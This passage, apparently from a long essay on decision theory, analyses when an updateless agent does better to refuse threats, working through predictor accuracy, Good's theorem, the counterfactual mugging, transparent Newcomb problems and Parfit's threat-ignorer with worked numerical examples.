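Refusing: *H* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))

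Yielding: *D* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*)

Suppose a target loses 10 by refusing a threat and 1 by yielding to it, and 5% of threateners are unconditional. At 99% accuracy, the average loss is 0.595 for refusing and 0.99 for yielding, so refusing is still better. At 90%, the losses are 1.45 and 0.905, so yielding is better. The break-even accuracy is about 95.2%. Mistakes matter this much because a refuser loses 10 each time a responsive threatener makes a threat by mistake, while a yielder avoids a loss of only 1 each time one mistakenly doesn't.

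Solving for *r* gives the general condition. Refusing wins when:

*r* > (*H* − *qD*) / ((1 − *q*)(*H* + *D*))

If there are no unconditional threateners, this reduces to *H*/(*H* + *D*). The table applies both limits to problems already described. The third column assumes perfect prediction, and the fourth assumes that every threatener is responsive.

| Problem | Cost of yielding and of punishment | Refusing wins if the unconditional share is below | Refusing wins if accuracy is above |
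|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million and $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| Casselman's example | 20 and 100 | 20% | 83.3% |
| The small victim | 1 and 10 | 10% | 90.9% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The more severe the punishment is compared with the demand, the fewer unconditional threateners or mistakes the updateless victim can tolerate while still refusing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a predictor need not be perfect to create problems of this kind, and give 90% accuracy as an example. That is enough to favor cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating with a player who matches one's choice 90% of the time earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2. It would also be enough to favor refusing in counterfactual blackmail, but not if the victim would lose ten times as much from punishment as from yielding.

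Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem about predictors, requires much less accuracy. A person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Neal (2026) explains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that evidential reasoning favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. If the larger prize is only ten times the smaller one, the threshold is 55%. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also gives 55% as the break-even point, for a version in which the predictor reads the agent's policy directly.

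A predictor accurate enough to make one-boxing worthwhile may be far too unreliable to make refusing a threat worthwhile. Someone who takes one box gives up the small prize and wins the large one if the predictor is right. Someone who refuses a threat saves only the small amount if the predictor is right and loses the large amount if it is wrong.

Neal, who thinks taking both boxes is rational in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, argues that a predictor could use statistics about groups of people to achieve useful but limited accuracy. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts, which nobody can now do. If he is right, refusing severe threats from someone who relies on ordinary statistics will often be a bad policy, even by the updateless calculation.

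The result also depends on what happens after a mistaken threat. If responsive threateners back down when they meet an unexpected refusal, a refuser loses only 0.5 on average, however accurate the threateners are. At 90% accuracy, refusing would then be better than yielding, which loses 0.905 on average. But a threatener can't back down after releasing a virus that only payment can stop.

A threatener with a good overall record may still be bad at predicting refusers. Neal discusses a fictional oracle who is right 99% of the time, apparently by sorting contestants into groups. He notes that a contestant with an unusual background may doubt that this record applies to her. Suppose 99 out of 100 people in some group yield to threats, and a threatener predicts that everyone in the group will yield. The threatener is right 99% of the time but wrong about the one person who would refuse. That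 person receives the threat anyway and loses 10 instead of 1.

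## Which evidence and which demands does an updateless agent still respond to?

The break-even calculation assumed that all threats look the same, so the victim had to yield to all of them or refuse all of them. In practice, a victim can often tell threats apart. For example, one may come with a signed contract, and another from a gang with a long record of punishing refusals. An updateless victim may respond to each differently, and sometimes it does best by yielding to the threats that look most credible. That depends on whether the evidence of credibility would have appeared regardless of the victim's policy.

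### A brand and a contract

Take again the victim who loses 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished, where 5% of potential threateners are unconditional and the rest predict its policy perfectly. Refusing everyone loses 0.5 on average, and yielding to everyone loses 1. Suppose the unconditional threateners all belong to a sect that punishes every refusal as a religious duty, and all members have a brand that outsiders cannot copy. The victim can now yield to those with the brand and refuse everyone else. Responsive threateners have no brand, so they foresee a refusal and stay away. The victim loses 1 in the 5% of cases where it meets a sect member, which averages to 0.05.

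Here the victim acts on evidence that a threat is credible, just as an updateful victim would. This is safe because yielding to people with the brand does not increase their number.

Suppose the brand is replaced with an enforceable contract that obliges the signer to punish any refusal. Anyone can sign one, and all the sect members have. If the victim yields only to threats backed by a contract, every responsive threatener foresees this, signs, and makes its demand. The victim then loses 1 every time, twice what it would lose by ignoring contracts and refusing everyone.

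A threatener who turns up with either the brand or the contract will certainly punish a refusal, so the two are equally good evidence that the threat is credible. An updateful victim yields to both. An updateless victim treats them differently because its policy affects how many people turn up with contracts but not how many turn up with brands.

Many marks will fall somewhere in between. If a share *f* of responsive threateners can get hold of the mark, yielding to it alone loses:

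0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × *f* × 1

This is less than 0.5 as long as *f* is below about 47%. At that point, 5 unconditional threateners and 45 responsive ones out of every 100 would bear the mark. One in ten of those with the mark would then be unconditional, which matches the earlier threshold, *D*/*H*. The victim can therefore keep using that threshold, provided it counts everyone who would bear the mark if the victim were known to yield to the mark.

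A mark that is expensive to acquire may work almost as well as the brand. If a threatener gains 1 when the victim yields and a contract costs 2 to set up, no responsive threatener will sign one for this victim alone. But if the same contract works against ten victims, it costs 0.2 per victim, and signing becomes worthwhile.

The victim may also learn something about threateners in general. Suppose the police are about to publish a reliable estimate of the share of threateners who are unconditional. There is a 20% chance that the estimate will be 21% and an 80% chance that it will be 1%, for an average of 5%. A victim who refuses whatever the estimate is still loses 0.5 on average, while one who refuses at 1% and yields at 21% loses 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The victim's policy doesn't affect what the police find, so the victim should read the estimate and act on it.

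### Why free information can hurt

Refusing to act on a genuine contract seems to conflict with Good's theorem, a well-known result in decision theory that I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing what to do. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

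The proof compares two ways of choosing an act *a* when an observation could have any of several results *e*:

Choosing at once: the maximum over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

Looking first: Σ P(*e*) × the maximum over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)

An agent who chooses before looking must take the same act for every *e*, while an agent who looks first can take the best act for each. Looking first therefore never has lower expected utility.

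Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with an even-money bet of $1 on a racehorse. The bettor can listen to a free tip before betting. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse has an 80% chance of winning after that forecast and a 30% chance otherwise. Betting without listening is worth 10 cents on average, while listening and betting only if the tipster forecasts a win is worth 30 cents.

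The proof requires that the agent maximise expected utility and update by conditioning, and that the possible results of the observation not overlap. Ahmed and Salow add that making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. Listening to a tip on a horse meets this condition because it does not change how the horse runs. A threatener, however, may well behave differently because the victim will see its contract, which would violate the condition.

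The simplest version of the threat game has no unconditional threateners. If the victim can't see a contract, the threatener gains nothing by signing one, and the victim refuses and loses nothing. If the victim will see the contract and respond by yielding, the threatener signs and the victim loses 1. Both lines of Good's proof use the same P(*e*), but in this game the probability of a contract is zero if the victim can't see it and one if the victim can. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rebuilds the proof step by step and explicitly requires that the probability of each answer not depend on what the agent chooses, which rules out such cases.

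Economists have studied the same effect in markets. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe two manufacturers of the same product who choose their output simultaneously and earn equal profits. If one of them sees the other's output before choosing her own, she earns less.

Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If both choose their output simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the follower can see the leader's output, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to make 3 and earn 9. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that the follower cannot credibly ignore what she has seen. Once the leader has made 6 units, sticking to 4 would earn the follower only 8. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that almost any game can be altered slightly so that a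 player has more information and does worse, unless the allowed alterations are limited.

An updateless follower would do better if the leader could foresee her policy. If she made 4 units regardless of how many the leader made, the leader's best response would be to make 4 too. She would do even better by always making 6, because the leader would then cut back to 3 and she would earn 18. Choosing by policy can therefore help an agent pressure others as well as resist pressure.

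Sometimes access to information harms both sides. In a game from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can buy information about the other's move at a low price, so the other switches to a safe strategy to avoid being exploited. Both then earn less, and the player who can buy the information would prefer to commit to ignoring it.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such examples compare equilibria of two different games. He argues for embedding both situations in one larger game of incomplete information, and shows that a player whose information alone improves is then never worse off in equilibrium. This suggests that the harm arises when other players' information changes too. In the market example, the leader also learns something, because he knows that the follower will see his output. Similarly,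 a victim who secretly discovers a contract is safer than one who receives it in the post. But secrecy does not protect the victim from a predictor that can foresee the victim giving in without knowing what the victim has read.

Ahmed and Salow criticise Good's theorem for reasons unrelated to predictors, and defend a weaker principle they call Conditionality, according to which a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can freely do so. This counts taking the same act whatever the answer as a form of dependence, so she keeps all her original options and gains some new ones. An updateless victim has this kind of choice, since it can read any contract and still choose the policy of refusing whether or not there is one. As long as threateners respond only to its policy, and not to its ability to read contracts, that ability cannot make it worse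 off.

An updateful agent has no such protection and may pay to stay ignorant. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent will learn what is in the opaque box unless she pays $1. She follows evidential decision theory and knows that she would take both boxes after seeing the contents. The predictor would probably foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so she pays to avoid learning what is in it.

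Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than a case in which ignorance achieves nothing. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds, with a 90% chance of red after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red regardless of the coin. His captors erase his memory after the first round. If he does not pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may have arranged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, although paying does not affect the coin.

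Leaving a threatener's contract unopened may prevent the threat or may only spare the victim bad news. Threateners who know that the victim never opens contracts have no reason to sign them, but if they have signed anyway, the victim avoids only the news. An updateless agent doesn't need to leave the contract unopened to keep refusing. Isaacs and Levinstein say that functional decision theory, which also refuses to pay in John's case, isn't managing the news.

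### When refusing deters nobody

The same test applies to demands. Suppose a bank tells a borrower to pay this month's instalment or lose the house. If the bank would recover its money by selling the house, it has its own reason to repossess, so this is a warning and not a threat. In the terms of the earlier model, every bank is unconditional. A policy of paying costs the borrower the instalment, say 1, and a policy of refusing costs the house, say 10, so the borrower should pay.

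The borrower's policy may still affect an earlier decision, since a bank that expected the borrower to refuse to repay would not have made a loan the borrower wanted. In an ordinary bargain, each side prefers the exchange to never having met, so a reputation for refusing drives away people one wants to deal with. But the victim of a threat is glad when the threatener goes elsewhere.

The case is harder if the house is worth less than the legal fees. The bank then loses money by repossessing it, so its announcement is a threat, but it may carry out the threat to keep its other borrowers paying. If it would repossess the house whatever it expected this borrower to do, refusing to pay is still a bad policy.

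Taxes have a similar structure. A government may spend more on prosecuting one small evader than it recovers, but it has little reason to exempt a citizen who is known to refuse, since an exemption would encourage others. The citizen's policy barely affects the chance of prosecution, so the updateless calculation gives the same answer as the ordinary one. Taxes are also partly a bargain, because citizens benefit from what other people's taxes pay for. If all taxpayers followed a policy of refusing, the demands might stop, but roads and courts would lose their funding.

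### Punishing one refuser to frighten a group

Stuart Armstrong considers threats against groups in a LessWrong post, *Blackmail, continued* (2014). He describes American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will accept a lesser charge and avoid a trial. For this to keep working, the prosecutors must occasionally try someone who rejects the offer and obtain a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will reject such offers may still be the one they make an example of. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

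A rough model shows when this is so. Suppose a prosecutor threatens 100 defendants with trial. Each defendant loses 1 by pleading guilty and 10 by going to trial, while the prosecutor gains 1 from each plea and loses 5 from each trial. If she lets anyone off for refusing to plead guilty, all the others will refuse too. When one defendant refuses, she goes to trial, losing 5 to protect the other 99 pleas. She would do this even if she had foreseen the refusal, so the defendant who refuses loses 10 instead of 1.

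If 17 defendants refuse together, trying them all costs 85 and protects only 83 pleas, so she no longer gains by it. Refusers need to make up about a sixth of the group, whatever its size. An updateless agent who knows that enough other defendants reason exactly as it does can count their refusals along with its own, and refuse. One reply to Armstrong imagines ten updateless agents among a thousand others, which is far too few in this model.

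Armstrong says the prosecutor can exempt updateless defendants and go on threatening everyone else only if she can recognise them and the other defendants know that she can. Otherwise the others will see people escape by refusing and try it themselves. A defendant's ability to resist therefore depends partly on what other defendants believe. Another commenter compares the typical prosecutor to a simple script that threatens everyone and seeks the harshest punishment for anyone who refuses, so no signal from an individual defendant would change what the prosecutor does.

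*Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the related question of whether ten people with $1,000 each are easier to extort than one person with $10,000. If the ten do not coordinate, a threatener can extort them one at a time. But if they all retaliate for an attack on any of them, the threatener gains less from each than from the one person with $10,000, and risks just as much. A single threat against all ten is also difficult because each may hold out hoping the others will pay, or refuse for fear that the others won't.

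Some of Armstrong's readers doubted that his example was blackmail. One pointed out that blackmail usually means an unjustified threat, and that these prosecutors are applying valid law. Another doubted that prosecuting someone on many charges costs much more than prosecuting on a few. If that is right, a prosecutor who is going to trial anyway gives up little by adding charges, and announcing them is closer to a warning than to blackmail.

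### Does a threat need a baseline?

Philosophers have long argued about whether something counts as a threat only by comparison with a baseline of normal conduct. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces the usual approach to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, and most accounts of coercion since then have included some kind of baseline. According to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events, so someone makes a threat by attaching worse consequences to an action than it would ordinarily have. Harry Frankfurt thought this baseline too unstable. For example, a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer.

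Nozick also considered using what morality requires as the baseline, which can conflict with using what normally happens. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts his example of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Compared with the usual sale, the new condition makes the addict worse off, so it looks like a threat. If the supplier morally should not supply the drug at all, he is making an offer by the moral standard. Nozick called it a threat, but in a case about a slave-owner he gave precedence to the moral baseline.

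An agent that wants to refuse threats while accepting trades seems to need a way to tell them apart. According to the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a blackmailer leaves the victim with two options that are both worse than the default, in which the blackmailer does nothing. In a trade, both options are better than the default. But once the demand has arrived, the default can no longer happen, and the agent can't tell from the payoffs of the remaining options whether it faces blackmail or a trade. Without a default for comparison, leaving someone's car intact could pass for a charitable gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be how it feels to have an intuition against cooperating, in which case a rule against giving in to blackmail relies mostly on intuition to identify what to refuse.

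*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a possible definition of the default, as what the other party would do if it simply maximised its own utility. According to the essay itself, this definition gives odd results. For example, a pure egoist would not help a stranger in an emergency, so a law that punishes people for failing to help is technically extortion, even though the average person benefits from it.

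One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposes distinguishing blackmail from trade by asking what the other party would do if it did not expect incentives to influence the victim. Suppose a passer-by demands $1,000 from a parent to pull their drowning child out of a pond. He is blackmailing the parent if he would have saved the child anyway, but offering a trade if he would have walked on. Another commenter replies that an agent whom incentives cannot influence is not well defined, since it must respond to something.

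An updateless agent with unlimited time would not need to classify demands as threats. It could forecast how others would treat it under each policy and compare the results. The parent should refuse to pay if the passer-by saves the children of parents known to refuse, and should pay if he lets those children drown.

A bounded agent, with limited time and knowledge, cannot compare every policy. It could instead ask whether a reputation for refusing proposals of this kind would bring it fewer of them, and whether that would leave it better off. Against a responsive extortionist, both answers are yes. A borrower with that reputation would receive fewer loans and be worse off, and a lone defendant would face the same charges. By the same test, the agent would also bargain hard with a merchant who lowers his prices for stubborn customers, even though nobody would call his prices a threat.

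This shortcut depends on how the agent sorts proposals into kinds. A bank and an extortionist may both write that the recipient must pay or lose the house. If the agent answers both letters the same way, it will either lose its house to the bank or attract extortionists. To tell them apart, it must estimate what the sender would do to someone who was certain to refuse. That estimate is also a baseline, but a forecast rather than a standard of normal or proper conduct. The addict, for example, only needs to know whether the supplier would go back to selling the dose for $20.

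## How is refusing a credible threat like paying in the counterfactual mugging?

A victim whose policy is to refuse may still receive a threat that it knows the threatener will carry out. It then loses 10 by refusing, when it could have lost 1 by giving in. The policy is justified only by the losses it avoids in other cases, which the victim knows did not occur. Decision theorists have mostly debated this kind of trade through the counterfactual mugging, which involves no threats.

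Vladimir Nesov posed the problem on LessWrong in March 2009, and the site's topic page *Counterfactual Mugging* lists the main posts that followed. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, says that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent knew nothing about the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again. Judged from before the toss, the two policies are worth:

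Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing: $0

After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Nesov pointed out that an agent with advance notice could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to pay, but this agent had no notice. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, if there are any, so the agent can't count on a copy elsewhere collecting the $10,000.

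In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a short program that starts an AI with $100. If the AI loses the coin toss, the program runs its decision algorithm and deducts $100 if the algorithm pays. If the AI wins, the program runs Omega's prediction of what the algorithm would have done after losing, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that it would have paid. With perfect prediction, an algorithm that pays ends with nothing after a loss and $10,100 after a win, an average of $5,050. One that refuses ends with $100 either way. Both outcomes depend on how the algorithm responds to losing, so the AI still considers both after it has lost. Omega's prediction doesn't have to be perfect. With these sums, paying is better on average as long as it makes a favourable prediction more than one percentage point more likely.

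*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game that is equivalent to the counterfactual mugging but needs no generous stranger. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she is tempted to show it, because Bob will then say zero. But Bob can work out her policy. If she shows only low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 on each high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob will say one half and she will lose 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, giving up 25 cents to save 75 cents on a high card that she knows she doesn't have. People do something similar when they refuse on principle to answer a question, even though an honest answer would make them look good.

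### The two problems side by side

In this example, the victim loses 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished. Of the potential threateners, 5% are unconditional and the rest foresee the victim's policy perfectly. The table compares refusing threats with yielding to them, and compares paying Omega with keeping the money.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless policy | pay | refuse |
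| Case the agent knows to be actual | the coin landed tails | the threatener is unconditional |
| Prior probability of that case | 50% | 5% |
| Extra loss from the policy in that case | $100 | 9 |
| Case the evidence has excluded | the coin landed heads | the threatener is responsive |
| Prior probability of that case | 50% | 95% |
| Gain from the policy in that case | $10,000 | 1 |
| Average gain by the prior | $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 |

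In both problems, the agent accepts a loss in the situation it knows it is in, in return for a gain in one that its evidence has ruled out. But the ratio of gain to loss is very different. Omega's prize is a hundred times the payment, so paying would still be the better policy if the coin landed heads only one time in a hundred. Refusing a threat gains 1 or loses 9, so responsive threateners must outnumber unconditional ones by more than nine to one for refusal to be the better policy. People who find it obvious that they should pay Omega may be responding to the size of the prize, and that intuition lends little support to accepting a severe punishment to avoid meeting a small demand.

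The comparison also requires that the victim cannot tell the two kinds of threatener apart by looking. Omega's reward after heads depends on the same response that the agent has to give after tails. Similarly, responsive threateners stay away because the victim would refuse a threat just like the one it has received. Refusing threats from people with the sect's brand would not deter responsive threateners, so an updateless victim yields to those threats.

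The two problems also differ in what the evidence rules out. Seeing tails rules out heads whether the agent's policy is to pay or refuse, but a threat rules out a responsive threatener only if the victim's policy is to refuse. Victims whose policy is to yield receive threats from both responsive and unresponsive threateners. A victim who hasn't yet settled on a policy therefore can't tell from the threat alone which kind it has met.

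### When the threat never comes

The agent's policy doesn't affect how the coin lands, but it may determine whether a threat arrives. Suppose every threatener is responsive and infallible, like the researcher with the virus in Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail. An agent that refuses then receives no threats, so it never loses anything by refusing. This case is closer to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes than to the counterfactual mugging.

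Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if and only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When both are full, causal and evidential agents take both because the million is already there, while a functional agent leaves the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take the $1,000 if the other box were empty. Under the prior, before the agent looks, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full has an expected value of $990,010, and the policy of taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

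Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert. She will give the traveller a lift only if she believes the traveller will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Many people would pay her but still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may be because of how the two stories are told, or because people feel it is wrong to betray someone who saved their life.

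In both stories, the agent makes a small sacrifice and gets the large benefit in the same course of events. The refuser does even better against infallible threateners, because it never has to make the sacrifice. The stories are more alike if the predictor leaves the large box empty only when it foresees that the agent would take the $1,000 on finding it empty. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind then never finds the large box empty, just as a refuser never receives the threat.

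The LessWrong post *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where updateless reasoning benefits the agent in the situation where it decides, from "mixed-upside" cases such as the counterfactual mugging, where the benefit goes to versions of the agent that it no longer thinks are real when it decides. One commenter objected that the benefit goes to another possible self in both types. The commenter said the types differ because an agent in an all-upside case can make its own situation impossible by acting differently, while an agent in the mugging exists whatever it does. Another contributor agreed and added that a commitment in an all-upside case rules out possibilities in a way that is certain to be an improvement, while a commitment in a mixed-upside case is a gamble.

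Refusing a threat becomes more like paying in the counterfactual mugging as unconditional threateners become more common. If there are none, refusing always saves 1. At 5%, refusing is a gamble worth 0.5 on average, and at 10% it is worth 0 on average. Responsive threateners who make mistakes also turn refusing into a gamble, but one less like the mugging. When one of them threatens a refuser by mistake, the same mistake would have led it not to threaten a yielder, so the threat still came because of the victim's policy. Only an unconditional threatener makes its demand whatever the victim's policy, as Omega does after tails.

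### Why pay after losing the toss?

Hardly anyone disputes that an agent who hears about the toss in advance should bind itself to pay. In discussing the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. By the same reasoning, the agent should pay Omega even though it never committed. However, with the transparent boxes, people who act as if they had committed usually find a million dollars in front of them because they are disposed to act that way. After tails, an agent who acts as if it had committed loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

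Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a follower of any decision theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, since its followers get more of what they want. That is true before the toss, but a parent who hears that the daughter has just lost Omega's toss will hope she keeps her $100. If she has received a threat from someone who punishes every refusal, the parent will hope she gives in.

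A second argument for paying is based on consistency over time. Before the toss, the agent would want its later self to pay, so refusing later contradicts what it wanted earlier. People reasonably change their plans when something unforeseen happens, but the plan to pay already accounted for the coin landing tails. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that an AI will not keep an inconsistent theory for long, because if it could change itself today into something that would pay in tomorrow's mugging, doing so would maximize its ordinary expected utility.

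This only works for future tosses. An updateful agent that rewrites itself today would leave out a toss it already knows it has lost, because it gains nothing by including it. Yudkowsky and Soares also report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. A defender of paying might answer that the coin, the payoffs and the predictor are the same whether the agent loses the toss tomorrow or lost it this morning. For the sceptic, the difference is that the agent now knows it can't get the $10,000.

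A third argument is that the agent may still care what happens if the coin lands heads, even after seeing tails. Wei Dai's proposal is close to this. His AI has preferences about how a whole set of programs runs, and the probabilities it gives to the programs are part of those preferences. Seeing tails therefore doesn't make it care less about what happens if the coin lands heads. But another agent might care only about cases that, as far as it knows, could still be actual. These preferences seem consistent, and the argument gives an agent that has them no reason to pay, because it assumes different preferences.

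The average of $4,950 can't settle the dispute by itself. All of the gain comes from cases in which the coin landed heads, and the sceptic doubts that these should count once the agent has seen tails. Using the average to show that they should count would be circular. The sceptic has a similar problem, though, because scoring payment as a plain loss of $100 already assumes that the heads cases no longer count.

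The agent might have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on cases it has ruled out. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads and paying will earn the real agent $10,000. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, and cares only about the real agent's money, paying is worth $4,950 again. But Omega may predict in some other way, and a threatener who only studies the victim's past behaviour gives the victim no reason to think it might be a simulation.

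A symmetric variant gives a stronger argument against ignoring excluded cases altogether. The topic page *Counterfactual Mugging* lists Chris Leong's 2019 post on the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A payer gains $9,900 either way. An updateful agent keeps its $100 because the reward depends on a response it isn't now making, so it never gets the reward, unless it treats its two possible responses as evidence about each other. Ignoring excluded cases therefore leaves it worse off than a payer however the coin lands. In Nesov's original problem, by contrast, a payer who sees tails ends up $100 poorer.

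A side bet can bring the original problem closer to this variant. An agent that bets $5,050 on tails at even odds before the toss, and pays Omega when asked, ends up with $4,950 however the coin lands. Similarly, the victim could pay 0.5 for a fair bet that returns 10 if the next potential threatener is unconditional. If it also refuses all threats, it loses 0.5 in every case, while a victim that yields and makes no bet loses 1. But an agent that can arrange such bets knows about the problem in advance, and could have made a binding commitment instead.

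### A predictor who rewards refusal

The case for paying also assumes that nobody rewards agents for being the kind that would refuse. In a reversed version of the problem, the agent has no decision to make. It meets No-mega, who is as honest and accurate as Omega and predicts what the agent would have done if they had never met and Omega had asked it for $100. No-mega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid.

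By the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares use, this is an unfair problem, since the outcome depends on how the agent would behave in a different one. That complaint has less force if the agent might meet either predictor. Suppose it is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise contains Omega, who will toss a coin as before. The two policies for answering Omega's request are then worth:

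Paying: (1 − *p*) × $4,950

Refusing: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better if *p* is below about 33%. If *p* is one half, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475. With that prior, an updateless agent that opens the box, finds Omega and loses the toss will keep its $100, even though it can see that No-mega isn't there. An updateless agent therefore pays only if its prior makes Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega. The usual statement of the mugging leaves out No-mega, and the $4,950 figure depends on that omission.

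Other people may also respond to a victim's policy on threats. For example, someone might prefer to work for a firm that would pay a ransom for its staff. If the victim also has a 20% chance of meeting someone who would give it 5 for being a yielder, a policy of yielding gains 1 on average from this, which is more than the 0.5 it would save by refusing threats.

The agent's choice also depends on when its prior was fixed. An updateless agent would keep its $100 if its prior already included the result of the toss, and would yield to the threat if its prior already included that this threatener was unconditional. If Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, it is hard to say how much the prior should leave out.

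### Refusing threats without paying Omega

Someone who would keep the $100 may still have good reasons to refuse a threat. The simplest is that refusing may deter later threats. If refusing today loses the victim 9 more than giving in would, and news of the refusal deters more than nine later demands for 1 each, refusing is worthwhile by causal reasoning alone. Nesov ruled out any similar reason for paying Omega by making the encounter unique. A victim who will never face another threat, and whose refusal nobody will hear about, doesn't have this reason either.

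The victim could also bind itself before any threat arrives, or try to become someone who refuses. In Schwarz's example, Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and could blackmail him. If she does and he exposes her, they both suffer, and he suffers more than if he had paid her hush money. She would leave him alone if she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway. This account gives people a reason to cultivate that disposition in advance, but it gives an unprepared victim no reason to refuse a threat that has already arrived.

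Another possibility is to accept updateless reasoning only in all-upside cases. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, it is quite possible to construct decision theories that do this, and asymptotic decision theory was one. An agent of this kind could keep its $100 and still refuse Soares and Fallenstein's researcher, as long as it was certain that the researcher would never release the virus against a refuser.

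The victim has to be certain that no threatener is unconditional. Suppose it thinks that one potential threatener in a thousand is. Under its prior, refusing still saves 0.99 on average. But if a threat arrives and the victim means to refuse, it must conclude that it has met that one in a thousand. Refusing saves only in cases where no threat came, and the victim now knows that those cases did not happen. If it gives them no weight, as when it kept the $100, it has to yield. It could make an exception when unconditional threateners are very rare, but it would need to explain why one in a thousand is rare enough and one in twenty is not.

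It is consistent for an agent to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, but keep the $100 in the counterfactual mugging and yield to a threat. MacDermott and colleagues note that being updateless makes no difference in that prisoner's dilemma, or in any other game where twins choose simultaneously, because neither twin has observed anything it could ignore.

Paying Omega also doesn't commit an agent to refusing threats. An updateless agent that thinks 20% of potential threateners are unconditional will pay Omega $100 after losing the toss, but it will give in to a threat, because 20% is above the 10% threshold.

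## Can it be rational to refuse when refusing now only makes things worse?

Suppose an unconditional threatener threatens an updateless victim that will never face another threat, and nobody will hear how the victim responds. The main philosophical objection to updateless theories is that refusing is pointless in such a case. The policy of refusing was meant to prevent threats, but this one has already been made, so refusing can no longer deter it and leaves both sides worse off than yielding would.

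A critic who makes this objection can agree that, before any threat arrives, a victim should even pay to become someone who refuses threats. But she denies that every act a good policy prescribes is rational.

### Parfit's coconut

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He uses the bomb to make the other man his slave. The slave cannot escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who openly ignores all threats whatever the consequences. Threatening him would then only hurt the master.

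Parfit agrees that it is rational for the slave to make this change, since he takes a small risk in return for almost certain freedom. Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will follow, and they both die. Parfit calls him "rationally irrational". He had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, but his refusal is still irrational because it is disastrous for him and better for no one.

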